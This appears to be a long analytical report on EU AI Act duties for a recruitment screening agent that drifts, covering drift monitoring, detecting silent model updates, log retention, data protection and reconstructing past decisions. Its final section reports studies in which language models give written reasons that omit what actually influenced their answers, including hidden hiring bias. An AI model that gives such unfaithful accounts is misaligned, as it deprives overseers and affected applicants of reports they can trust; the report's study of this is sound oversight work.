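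The design has problems that better data would not fix. A baseline of 20 interactions is far too short, since a shortlisting rate of 30% measured on 20 applicants has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Averaging also hides failures. No component counts for more than a tenth of the total, so any one of them could fall from 1 to 0 and, if the others stayed at 1, the index would still be at least 0.90, well above the alarm threshold. That includes the rate of human intervention, which the paper calls "the ultimate drift indicator". None of the twelve components measures differences between groups of people, so the index could stay nearly perfect even if the screening agent began to discriminate against older applicants.

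The index is a useful checklist of things to record. Waiting for three bad windows is a sensible guard against chance, though the paper gives no false-alarm rate for the rule. For the AI Act, plotting the index's twelve components separately would be more useful than averaging them.

### Testing for silent changes in a hosted model

The vendor rents its language model from a supplier and may not hear about every change. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offer versioned names, but only five document names that customers can pin to one fixed version. None gives outsiders a way to verify that the model they are using is the one in the published safety evaluation. The name "deepseek-chat" referred to ten successive releases over nineteen months.

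Researchers have developed cheap tests for such changes. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and some suppliers return the highest of these with the answer. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a model the single letter "x" many times and average the logarithm of each token's probability, because the values fluctuate slightly even when the model is unchanged. They compare the averages from two periods. To judge whether the difference is larger than chance would produce, they repeatedly shuffle the samples between the periods and count how often the shuffled averages differ by at least as much.

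On small open models, this method detected changes as small as a single step of fine-tuning. Checking a model every hour would cost about 14 cents a year. The researchers monitored 189 live services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, none of them in the 19 OpenAI services. They could not confirm the changes, because two of the suppliers they asked declined to give details and two did not reply. Only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned probabilities.

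A later method, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), needs only the model's ordinary answers. It uses prompts where two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied. At the lowest randomness setting, an unchanged model keeps alternating between the two, but even a tiny change to the model breaks the tie and one of them stops appearing. The team monitored 53 services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. A host's public changelog confirmed one of them, the replacement of a Mistral model with a different, larger one. The study left out expensive services, and the method failed on two services that hide the model's reasoning, so it is least proven on the leading models that a recruitment vendor might well use.

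These tests are so sensitive that an alarm alone means little for compliance. Either a change of graphics chips or a retrained model can trigger one, and neither method identifies the cause. They work best as a daily check that prompts the vendor to rerun its 1,000 applications. The vendor should read its contract first, since Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies have terms that forbid benchmarking or could be read that way.

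### Conformance as a rate that expires

The methods so far compare an agent with its own past. deVadoss would include the uncertainty in the declaration of conformity. A company would claim that a particular configuration fails in less than, say, 5% of a stated mix of cases, rather than declare that the system complies. The claim would have a stated confidence level and would lapse after a set number of cases. With a 5% limit and a 2.5% risk of wrongly passing a bad system, an audit of 400 cases allows at most 11 failures. The company would switch from the agent to another method if monitoring raised an alarm, the configuration changed or the claim expired.

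An agent that often changes will need many such audits, and each one is another chance for a bad version to pass by luck. The error budget is the total risk of this that the regulator accepts. In *Conformance as a Distribution*, simulated systems went through 24 audits in a row. Some versions were good, with a failure rate of 2%, and others sat exactly at the 5% limit. The results for three ways of spending the budget were:

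| Rule for each new audit | Good versions that passed | Series with at least one wrongful pass |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the permitted risk each time | 21% | 1% |
| Use the same 5% risk each time | 94% | 23% |
| "Alpha-investing": each pass earns back some of the budget | 92% | 34% |

Halving is safe but soon becomes unusable, because almost nothing can pass after about fifteen audits. deVadoss argues for considering alpha-investing because it limits the share of passes that are wrongful, which stayed at 2.7%. However, repeating the 5% test kept that share lower, at 1.6%, and also did better on both measures in the table. Alpha-investing offers a guarantee that the simpler rule lacks, but the simulation does not show a practical benefit from it, and all the paper's evidence is synthetic.

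The paper's most useful idea for the AI Act is an expiry date. Article 44 limits certificates from outside bodies to four years for Annex III systems, so the paper is not quite right that the Act's assessment has no expiry date. But no outside body certifies the recruitment vendor's system, and the vendor's own declaration does not lapse. An expiry date would make the vendor collect fresh evidence even if no alarm had sounded.

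deVadoss also proposes a strict definition of substantial modification. The company would compute a digest, a short code that changes whenever any part of the configuration does, and "any change to a is one", where *a* stands for the configuration. This has the merit of leaving nothing to argue about. But the configuration includes memory, so the screening agent would become a new system every time it noted a shop's change of address. Article 3(23) requires an effect on compliance or purpose, and this rule drops that condition. It could also miss changes that matter, since a digest of the vendor's own files stays the same when the supplier alters the hosted model without notice.

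A graded response fits the Act better. Abraham and Bucknall, writing mainly about general-purpose models, suggest that a company disclose any change to a component, update its documents when behaviour drifts past a threshold, and repeat the full evaluation when capabilities or refusals change markedly. Their thresholds are only illustrations. For the screening agent, a changed digest would be a reason to run the tests, and the results would help decide whether the change was substantial.

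### What a statistical alarm proves in law

An alarm is evidence of a change larger than chance would explain. It does not show that the change affects compliance, because a large enough sample can make a trivial shift statistically significant. With 100,000 applicants in each period, a rise in the shortlisting rate from 30% to 30.5% gives a z of 2.4. If accuracy is steady and all groups gain equally, it is hard to see which requirement the rise would affect. Ferrario and Hatherley make a similar point about engineers' monitoring tools, which track a model's changes over time but cannot by themselves identify the ones that matter to the people relying on the system.

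The absence of an alarm proves even less. The ordinary test missed the fall in the older applicants' ratio to 0.80, which would matter a great deal to them. Sometimes a single record is better evidence than any number of scores. If the notes file contains the sentence "avoid people close to retirement", the vendor can tell that it has a problem without scores from 1,900 older applicants.

A drift test assumes that nothing has changed unless the data show otherwise, which favours a vendor with few data. But the Act requires the provider to demonstrate compliance, so "we found no significant change" is a weak answer from a vendor that tested 200 older applicants. It would be fairer to ask whether the data rule out an unacceptable result. This is also close to the legal question under the intermediate meaning of "affected", where a change counts when the January evidence no longer supports the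 declaration.

The January evidence was not very strong by that standard. The ratio of 0.97 came from 58 shortlisted applicants out of 200 and 240 out of 800. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.76 to 1.23, so the first assessment could not rule out a true ratio of 0.80 among applicants in general. To rule out a true ratio below 0.90 from a measured ratio of 0.97, the vendor would have needed about 11,000 test applications, some 2,300 of them from people over fifty. Rerunning the fixed set can still show that the agent has changed since January, but not that it was fair to begin with.

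An alarm can also come long after the change it detects. In one of deVadoss's simulations, the failure rate jumped from 2% to 8% halfway through a stream of 2,000 cases. The monitor raised an alarm in only 45% of the streams, after an average of 490 further cases. A jump to 20% triggered it in every stream, after 55 cases on average. If the screening agent's vendor dates a modification from the first failed test, hundreds of applicants may already have gone through the changed system. Checking their rankings depends on what the vendor and the retailer recorded at the time.

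## What must be logged, and how long the logs are kept

Article 12 of the Act makes record-keeping part of a high-risk system's design. The system must "technically allow for" the automatic recording of events throughout its lifetime, so a diary that an engineer fills in after each release is not enough. In the amended text, as marked up by Osborne Clarke, the logs have to capture events relevant to three aims:

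- identifying situations that may lead to a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, or to a substantial modification
- the provider's post-market monitoring
- the deployer's own monitoring of the system in use.

The Act's wording on substantial modification means that a vendor has to log the state of the agent as well as its results. A list of every score the screening agent gave in June might show that older applicants were doing worse, but the vendor could not tell from it whether the agent's notes, its model or the applicants had changed.

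Article 12 requires that a system be able to log, and the separate duties to keep logs cover only logs the system has generated. A retailer that turned logging off might therefore argue that it had no logs to keep. The argument is weak because Article 12 covers the system's whole lifetime and deployers must follow the provider's instructions. A vendor can still avoid the dispute by not including an off switch for logging.

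### What the Act leaves open

The Act lists specific records for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification. These systems identify people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a police database. Their logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

That list would suit the screening agent badly. It omits the model version and the agent's memory, and it covers input data only when the search finds a match. In recruitment, that would mean keeping the applications of shortlisted candidates and discarding those of the other candidates, who are the most likely to have lost out if the scores drifted.

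For all other high-risk systems, the provider decides which events to log, in what format and in how much detail, as long as the logging is "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system". The Act does not require tamper-proof logs either, as Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* points out. The article, written by the developer of a log-signing tool, goes too far in arguing that a log has no value as evidence if someone could have altered it unnoticed. Investigators often rely on ordinary business records. But a vendor accused of discrimination would have an obvious motive to edit its logs.

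The proposed remedy is to sign each entry with a key that the agent does not hold, and to link each signature to the previous one, so that any later change breaks the chain. This protects an entry once it is signed, but it does not help if the agent's software recorded the wrong thing or left something out.

Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe, where relevant, how the deployer can collect, store and interpret the logs. Without that description, the retailer could keep logs for months that nobody on its staff could read.

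### The draft standards

Two technical standards should supply much of the missing detail. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on logging for AI systems, and prEN 18229-1 is a European standard written for the Act. In June, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one had reached public enquiry. The European standard builds on the international one and adds a table linking its clauses to the Act. Because of that link, a system that follows the standard can gain a "presumption of conformity", which means that authorities presume it complies with the matching articles of the Act.

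Neither standard appears to have been published by early December 2026. The enquiry on the European draft was due to end on 27 July, according to the Serbian standards institute (ISS) entry, *naSRPS EN 18229-1:2026* (2026). The catalogue page from CEN, a European standards body, *prEN 18229-1* (2026), gives a publication date of 30 May 2027, about six months before the high-risk rules start to apply to recruitment. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary measure that may speed up publication by letting delayed AI standards skip the final vote after a positive enquiry, leaving any comments for the next version.

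The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a published standard creates the presumption of conformity only after the Commission has reviewed it against the Act and cited it in the EU's Official Journal. The standard on quality management, EN 18286, was ready in July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026). In late November, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the drafting of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

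The draft international standard, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), describes a log entry as a timestamp, a source, an event type, the data itself and, where useful, a severity level. Logs can also include "status snapshots" of the system at one moment. The draft's triggers for logging include model drift, signs of unwanted bias and human interventions. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, notes that the draft imposes no fixed schema. But the provider must explain and justify in its technical documentation how it chose the events to log, and must specify how the system handles failures such as a full log.

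The drafters concede in their introduction that developers "cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running", which is especially true of agents. In January the vendor had no reason to think remarks about weekend work would matter, and by the time it had one, it could no longer record the sessions it had missed.

The European draft goes further on modification. It has a clause on events that indicate potential substantial modifications, and it requires the provider to keep reassessing which events to log. An event can also be an expected change that does not happen, for example if the monthly clearing of the notes file fails to run.

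The draft defines traceability for the purposes of Article 12. The logs must allow an authority or the provider to reconstruct enough of how the system was functioning to verify that it conformed to the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This is close to verifying that the agent still matches its assessed baseline. A log of scores alone would not be enough, nor would a log that recorded the model version but not the notes. The draft's wording could still change before publication.

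### A record of one step

Suppose the screening agent scores application 4417 on 14 June 2028. AAIF, a foundation that promotes open standards for AI agents, recommends recording what an agent requested, what actually happened, and which versions of the model and the policy were active. For this step, a useful record might look like this:

| Field | Example | Main legal aim |
|---|---|---|
| Time and trace number | 10:42:07 UTC, trace 88213, step 3 | All three, because it links this step to the others |
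| Model version | The exact version name returned by the supplier | Detecting a substantial modification |
| Instruction version | Version 12, with weights 50/30/20 and a cut-off of 7 | Detecting a substantial modification |
| Memory read | Notes file, version 31 | Detecting a substantial modification |
| Input | Link to the stored application and the text extracted from it | Post-market monitoring |
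| Tool called | "Record score" for application 4417: 6, 6 and 9 | Post-market monitoring |
| Result | Database confirms a total of 6.6, below the cut-off | Post-market monitoring and the retailer's monitoring |
| Memory written | None at this step | Detecting a substantial modification |
| Human approval | Recruiter 12 approved the shortlist at 11:15, with no changes | The retailer's monitoring, and risks from weak oversight |

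The log needs separate fields for the tool call and its result because they can differ. For example, the agent might try to save a score of 6.6, but an error leaves the old score of 8 in the database. The log should also include the text extracted from a PDF, because the original file doesn't show whether it was read incorrectly.

Some changes happen outside any task. If an engineer edits the instructions or gives the agent access to a new folder, the log should contain the old and new versions and the name of whoever made the change. The vendor can store each version of the instructions and notes once and put only the version number in each record.

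Storage is unlikely to be the main obstacle to keeping logs. If the agent handles 5,000 applications a month, makes five model calls for each, and the vendor keeps 40 kilobytes of text per call, the logs grow by about one gigabyte a month, and an office laptop could hold decades of them. The stronger reasons for deleting logs come from data protection law.

### Six months of logs and nine months of drift

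Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Article 26(6) imposes the same duty on deployers.

Six months can be too short to reveal slow drift. Suppose the retailer receives 5,000 applications a month, 1,000 of them from people over fifty. The agent shortlists a steady 30% of the younger applicants, but the ratio between the two groups' selection rates slips by 0.02 a month, from 0.97 in January to 0.81 in September. The vendor and the retailer both delete each log after six months. On 30 September the position is:

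| Period | Applicants over fifty shortlisted | Ratio | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 855 of 3,000 (28.5%) | 0.95 | Deleted |
| April to June | 801 of 3,000 (26.7%) | 0.89 | Kept |
| July to September | 747 of 3,000 (24.9%) | 0.83 | Kept |

Comparing the first quarter with the third in the two-proportion test gives a z of about 3.2, enough to trigger an alarm even at the stricter threshold for twenty metrics. But the vendor can now compare only the second quarter with the third, which gives a z of 1.6 and no alarm. As long as the drift continues at this pace and the vendor keeps deleting old logs, each comparison of consecutive quarters will give about the same result.

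The deletion also removes evidence of the cause. If a recruiter's remark in February started the drift, the record of that session was deleted in August. The agent's note may still be in the file, but nobody can tell when the agent wrote it or what prompted it.

Article 18 requires the vendor to keep the technical documentation, the quality-management documents and the declaration of conformity available to the authorities for ten years after release, which for this agent means until January 2038. The documentation includes the January test reports, so in 2037 the vendor will still be able to show how it tested the agent, but it may have no record of how the agent ranked any real applicant in its first year.

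A vendor that deletes all its logs after six months may not comply with Article 19, because six months is the minimum and the period must also be appropriate to the system's purpose. The Act names identifying substantial modifications among the aims of logging, so it seems reasonable to keep the logs for as long as a modification would take to show up. The vendor could reply that the system's purpose is to rank applicants and that hiring for shop jobs is over within weeks, but the aim of identifying modifications weakens that reply.

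CEN's draft European standard would have providers keep logs for longer if a possible harm is irreversible, until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. Rejecting a job applicant can be such a harm, because the applicant can rarely get the job once the shop has hired somebody else. A smaller retailer with 200 older applicants a month would need about 1,900 of them in each period to detect a fall from 29% to 25%, so its logs would have to go back about nineteen months to cover two periods.

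The vendor can preserve most of the comparison after deleting the individual records by keeping monthly totals, such as "855 of 3,000", along with dated versions of the instructions and the model's name. It can keep the totals for much longer than the records because a total of that size does not identify anyone. But the vendor can use totals to answer only the questions it anticipated. If an authority asks in October about women returning from a career break, the vendor cannot answer from a table of selection rates by age.

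### Personal data in logs and memory

The Act leaves EU data protection law in force. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company may hold only the personal data it needs, for only as long as it needs it. These limits apply to the screening agent's logs, which contain thousands of people's work histories and record how quickly each recruiter works.

*Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), lists strict retention periods, a selective no-log policy and disabling stored memory as possible measures. But the same chapter also recommends traceability and ways to make an agent's behaviour repeatable, which depend on keeping records. The guidance is general and does not judge any particular use of agents.

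According to Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*, people's rights to see, correct or erase their data can extend to an agent's memories and logs, and excessive logging can become intrusive monitoring. Letslaw's *AEPD Guidance on the Use of Agentic AI* says the Spanish authority also wants companies to pseudonymise their records, replacing names with codes and keeping the key elsewhere.

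Suppose an applicant whom the agent ranked low asks the retailer in the second month to erase all her data. The rules are slightly circular here, because the Act's six-month minimum applies unless data protection law provides otherwise, while the GDPR's right to erasure does not apply where a company needs the data to comply with a legal obligation. The most sensible reading is that the retailer may keep what Article 12 requires for the six months, and must erase anything that isn't needed for any of the three aims, such as a photograph in her CV. After six months its position is weaker, because it has to justify the longer period itself. A written explanation of how long drift takes to detect would be a good start.

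The agent's notes file is working memory rather than a log, so the duty to keep logs gives the retailer no reason to refuse a request to erase personal data from it. If the file contains "Ms Novak left her last job because of back pain", the retailer will probably have to delete the sentence on request. Deleting it may change the agent's scores, and any older copy of the file that still includes the sentence raises the same problem. The vendor could log that someone removed a note on a certain date for data protection reasons, without repeating what the note said. An investigator would then at least know that the agent's memory changed that day.

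The vendor could avoid the problem by limiting the notes to facts about shops and schedules, which also curbs drift. It could then keep every version of the file for years with little risk to anyone's privacy.

The vendor can separate the personal content of the logs from the rest. The record of application 4417 would contain the versions, the scores and an age band such as "over fifty", while a separate file under the retailer's control would link the number to a name and a CV. The retailer could delete a person's entry in that file without breaking a chain of signatures. The separation also reduces what a leak would expose and lets the two parts have different deletion dates. Deleting the entry would not automatically make the remaining record anonymous, because an unusual combination of scores and times may still point to one person.

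### When several companies hold the records

Both retention duties apply only to logs "under their control". That wording is fair to a company that never receives the logs, but it leaves gaps when the agent, the model and the tools belong to different firms. If the screening agent runs on the retailer's computers and calls a model on the supplier's servers, the records might be spread out like this:

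| Record | Likely holder | Duty to keep it under Articles 19 and 26 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's steps, notes and instruction versions | The retailer, and the vendor if it receives copies | Yes, for whoever controls them |
| Recruiters' approvals | The retailer | Yes, if the agent logs them automatically |
| Changes to the hosted model or its safety filters | The model supplier | None, because it is neither provider nor deployer of the agent |
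| Delivery of interview invitations | The email company | None, for the same reason |

The vendor may control none of the logs it needs to monitor its own agent. An authority can ask the vendor for access under Article 21, but only to logs the vendor controls. If it controls none, the authority would have to ask the retailer. The simplest solution is for the agent to send the vendor a copy of each record without the applicant's name. That makes the vendor another holder of personal data, so the two companies need to settle their roles under the GDPR. Iglesias reports in *AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial Intelligence From A Data Protection Perspective* that Spain's data protection authority thinks those roles need specific analysis when an agent uses outside services or is itself another company's service.

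The vendor depends on its contract for the supplier's records, because the information gap that Punzi and colleagues describe continues after release. The vendor could use the written agreement that Article 25(4) requires to ask for the exact model version with every answer, notice of any change to the filters, and a minimum period for which the supplier keeps its own records. The Commission may publish voluntary model terms for contracts with suppliers of tools and components, which would help small vendors with little bargaining power. Those who publish tools under a free and open-source licence do not have to make such an agreement, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. A vendor that uses a free and open-source PDF reader therefore has to log the reader's version and output itself.

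Even complete records are hard to use together unless each company stores the same trace number and their clocks agree. If the retailer's database runs forty minutes slow, the combined log will show Recruiter 12 approving the June shortlist before the agent had scored application 4417. The international draft has the provider explain how accurate its timestamps are, which would reveal such a fault early.

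The contract should also cover what happens when it ends. If the retailer switches to another vendor in July, it still has to keep June's logs until at least December, and it may need the old vendor's software to read them. AAIF recommends a shared record format for this reason. If the logs aren't in such a format, the retailer should ask for a plain-text export, with an explanation of each field, before it cancels the account.

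## Reconstructing a decision after the agent has changed

Suppose a woman of 57 applies for a shop job, the screening agent scores her on 14 March 2028, and the retailer turns her down. On 4 September she complains that the agent marked her down because of her age. The retailer still has the logs, because the six-month minimum for keeping them runs for another ten days. But the agent's instructions, its notes, one of its tools and its language model have all changed since March.

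"Traceability" can mean being able to answer any of three questions about her case:

- What happened? To answer this, the retailer needs complete records of what the agent received, what it did and who approved the result.
- What caused it? To find out whether a particular note, tool result or step cost her the interview, the vendor has to change that one thing and run the agent again.
- Why did the model choose that score? This takes evidence about the model's internal workings, or an explanation from the model that there is good reason to trust.

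The Act's logging rules mainly help establish what happened. A company can answer that question fully and still be unable to answer the other two.

### What the trace shows

According to the trace, the agent read version 12 of its notes, fetched her application and extracted the text of her CV. It gave her 7 for customer service, 8 for shop experience and 4 for weekend availability, with the written reason "limited weekend availability". With weights of 50/30/20, her total was 6.7, below the cut-off of 7, and a recruiter approved the shortlist without her. A 6 for weekend availability would have raised her total to 7.1 and put her on the shortlist.

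The complaint therefore depends on one number, and the vendor can check the reason for it against the CV. If she wrote that she could work every Saturday, the reason looks wrong, and the vendor can see that without rerunning the agent. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) treats whether the evidence available to an agent during a run supports what it wrote as a separate test.

The trace can mislead an investigator if the software did not record what the model wrote. Khatchadourian analysed 2,957 recorded runs of agents on invented financial tasks. When the software could not find a valid decision in a model's answer, it filled in the last option on its list, and the log did not mark these cases. An investigator would see "quarantine" and assume the agent had chosen it. The 4 for weekend availability could mislead in the same way if the log holds only the number that reached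 the database. The model might have written "4, or 6 if Saturdays are enough".

Logs that record only an agent's outputs can also leave out the information needed to explain a failure. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, examined 184 failures that other researchers had published with output-only logs, and judged that developers could not reliably find the cause in at least 21% of them. How the records are organised matters too. In *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026), a language model searched the records of 44 runs by trading agents. When the files were linked and sorted by stage, it found all the evidence it was asked for, and all 44 decisions could be replayed. With the same files unsorted, it found 43.2% of the evidence, and no decision could be replayed.

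### What the snapshot restores

The vendor also saved a snapshot of the agent in March. Compared with September, it shows how much of the old agent the vendor can bring back:

| Part | 14 March | 4 September | Can the vendor restore it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Version 11 | Version 13 | Yes |
| Notes file | Version 12 | Version 47 | Yes, unless someone has had personal data erased from it |
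| Database tool | Returned the whole CV | Returns only the first page | No, but the log has the March response |
| Language model | The version assessed in January | A newer version, since July | No, the supplier retired the old one in August |
| Random choices and server conditions | Not recorded | Different on every run | No |

The easiest test is to give her application to the September agent. Suppose it scores her at 7.1 and shortlists her. Any of the four parts of the agent that have changed since March could explain the difference, so the new score doesn't prove that the March score was wrong.

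Even the parts that the vendor can restore may not be restored correctly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested snapshots in a simulated environment where tools fail at random. They used a fixed program instead of a language model to rule out the model as a source of differences. Five copies restored from the same snapshot always behaved identically to one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshot had omitted the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Saving that position removed every difference.

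A vendor would have missed this fault if it had only compared restored copies with each other, or if it had checked only final results, which never differed in these tests. The vendor should take a snapshot, let the agent carry on, then restore the snapshot and compare the restored run with the original. It has to do this in March, because by September it can no longer add whatever the snapshot left out.

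### Why a rerun can differ even with full logs

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) groups the causes of differences between an agent's runs by the layer where they arise. The best-known cause is random sampling. The software around a language model usually draws each token at random, according to the model's probabilities. A fixed "seed" makes the draws repeatable, but only if the probabilities are exactly the same each time.

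Often they are not, because computers round their results. A computer that keeps three significant digits adds 100 + 0.4 and gets 100, then adds another 0.4 and still gets 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 101. A supplier's servers process many customers' requests together, and the mix of requests can change the order of the additions. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which a token's score moved only from 24.625 to 24.5 at the 280th token, but a different token came out ahead and the rest of the text changed. Two of 188 requests to use a tool produced a different tool call when only the other requests on the server changed.

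Outside services change too, as the retailer's database did, and a seed has no effect on them. Once a supplier retires a model, customers can no longer rerun it.

Small differences add up over a long task. The screening agent makes five model calls per application, so a session with ten applicants takes fifty. If each call repeats with probability 0.99, given that all the earlier ones have, the whole session repeats with probability

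0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605.

If each call repeats 99% of the time, about four in ten fifty-call sessions would differ somewhere. The five calls about one applicant would all repeat about 95% of the time (0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95). For a whole fifty-call session to repeat 95% of the time, each call would have to repeat 99.9% of the time.

Hosted models may do much worse than 0.99. Pakhomov and Nijkamp re-sent identical requests to a hosted model with the same seed, and none of the four answers matched the original. On a server they controlled, all 34 matched. The hosted result rests on only four comparisons, made with a setting that allows a lot of randomness.

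An agent can reach the same decision by different paths. In one of Khatchadourian's setups, an agent reached the same decision in all three runs on 84% of cases, but used its tools in the same order on only 26%. On three cases, another agent made the same sequence of tool calls but reached different decisions.

### Playing back recorded answers

A replay can avoid these problems by not calling the model. The system in *The Log is the Agent* (2026) saves every response from the model and the tools. During a replay, it supplies the saved response whenever the software makes the same request. This works even after the supplier has retired the model. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a recorder for agents with a similar mode. It does not promise exact replay of hosted models, because the same prompt may produce a different response a month later.

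For the September complaint, playback would confirm that the agent's software combined scores of 7, 8 and 4 into 6.7 and left the complainant off the list. It could also reveal a fault in the weights or the cut-off. But it could not show whether the model would have given her more than a 4 without a particular note, because the log contains only responses to requests that the model received.

### Testing what caused the score

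The March notes contained the recruiter's remark about weekend work. It is natural to suspect that this note lowered her score, but the trace shows only that the model received both the note and her application. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that a claim about what in an agent's history caused its behaviour needs an experiment: restore the agent's state, change only the suspected cause, and let the agent continue. They describe four kinds of change, which could work like this here:

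| Change to the notes | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Remove the note about weekend work | Whether the note made a difference |
| Replace it with a note of the same length about parking | Whether any note in that place would have done the same |
| Keep the words but attribute them to someone else | Whether the source of the note matters |
| Add the note to an empty file | Whether the note has the effect by itself |

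A claim's apparent source can greatly affect whether a model corrects it. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp's summary of *The Self-Correction Illusion*, models were 23 to 93 percentage points more likely to correct a wrong claim when the same words no longer appeared as the model's own thought.

Because reruns vary, the vendor has to repeat each version many times. Suppose the March model were still available, and she reached the shortlist in 22 of 100 runs with the March notes, in 71 without the weekend note, and in 70 with the parking note. That would be strong evidence that the weekend note hurt her chances. It would not prove that the note decided the original run, since she might have missed the shortlist without it, as she did in 29 of the 100 reruns.

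It also would not settle her complaint about age. To test that, the vendor would have to change the dates in her CV so that she appeared to be 35. If she then reached the shortlist in 24 of 100 runs, her age probably had little direct effect on the score, though the note could still disadvantage older applicants as a group.

Because the March model has been retired, the vendor can run these tests only on its successor, and the results would describe a different agent. Nannini and colleagues make traceability conditional on the provider being able to replay saved states. With a hosted model, the provider can therefore realistically meet that condition only in a statistical sense, and only until the supplier retires the model.

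### How well software finds the faulty step

Running such tests on every step of every disputed case would be slow, so researchers have built tools that read a trace and identify the step responsible. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) introduced the first large benchmark for these tools, Who&When, which contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the agent at fault and the "decisive" step, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The best automated methods identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%.

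Scores have since risen a lot. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to map which steps relied on the results of earlier ones, then traces errors along those links. Newer models account for part of the improvement. Deng and colleagues ran one of the 2025 methods, which checks a trace step by step, on three 2026 models, and it found the right step in 22% to 27% of cases.

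Chen and colleagues built a second test, TraceElephant, from 220 failures with complete traces. Removing the agents' inputs and the description of the system cut step accuracy from 30% to 17%. Step accuracy reached only 33.3% even when the tool could rerun the system to check its guesses.

The highest scores come from Who&When Pro. As *ReCast* (2026) explains, its makers took successful runs, inserted an error and kept the runs that then failed, so they know which step was to blame. Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, trained a simple program on the words and letter patterns in each step, and tested it on both kinds of failure:

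| Test | Kind of failure | Method | Right agent or component | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Natural | Best methods in 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When | Natural | DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| TraceElephant | Natural | Full trace, with reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| TraceElephant | Natural | RecordRoute | Not tested | 27.1% |
| Who&When Pro | Inserted | RecordRoute | Not shown here | 90.9% |

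Much of the gap between 90.9% and 27.1% probably comes from traces left by the inserted errors. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined the two text systems in Who&When Pro that record the agent's reasoning. A program that read each step in isolation found the faulty one in 95% to 100% of runs. In one system, the recorded reasoning stopped after the inserted error, so picking the last step with reasoning was right 99.7% of the time. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the benchmark's single-agent runs because tools already find nearly all the errors in them. The screening agent is also a single agent, but its vendor should expect results closer to those for natural failures.

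All these tests start from a task that failed, but in recruitment nobody knows what score the applicant should have received. The tests also assign blame by different rules. Under the Who&When definition, the decisive step would be the score of 4 for weekend availability, if that was a mistake. TraceElephant instead blames a later checker who was supposed to catch the mistake and did not, which here would be the recruiter who approved the shortlist. A tool trained on one test's labels would assign blame by that test's rule, perhaps without the vendor noticing.

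The cause may also lie outside the disputed run. If the weekend remark dates from a session in February, a tool that reads only the March trace can at best identify when the agent read the note. In ChainSWE, a test of coding agents that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each task began from correct code, but 36.5% when they built on their own earlier work.

### Whether the model's reasons can be trusted

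A model can write a plausible reason that had little to do with its answer. The retailer would like to give the agent's words, "limited weekend availability", as the reason for the low score, but they may not explain it.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models began to favour A, which cut their accuracy by as much as 36%, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic slipped hints into questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

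*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found the same problem in hiring. Several models showed differences of up to 12% in interview rates by race or sex once the prompts included realistic details about the employer, and there was no sign of this bias in the models' written reasoning.

These models are old, and the reasons current ones give may include more of what influences them. A vendor can measure this on its own agent by adding the weekend note to the file, finding the test applicants whose result changes, and counting how often the note appears in the agent's stated reasons. If the note changed the result for 40 applicants but appeared in the reasons for only 28, anyone relying on the reasons alone would have missed its influence in 12 cases.

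The tools that look for faulty steps have the same weakness, because they depend heavily on written reasoning. When Xu and Gao removed that reasoning from one set of traces, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 58.8% to about 15%.

The reasons are still worth logging because the vendor can check whether they are true. "Limited weekend availability" is false if the CV shows otherwise, regardless of what influenced the model's output. But even an accurate reason would not rule out an effect of her age.

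### Update opacity

A recruiter who saw the application score 6.7 in March and 7.1 in September would want to know why. The philosopher Joshua Hatherley uses the term *update opacity* for cases where expert users cannot tell why the current version of a model gives a different output from an earlier version for the same input.

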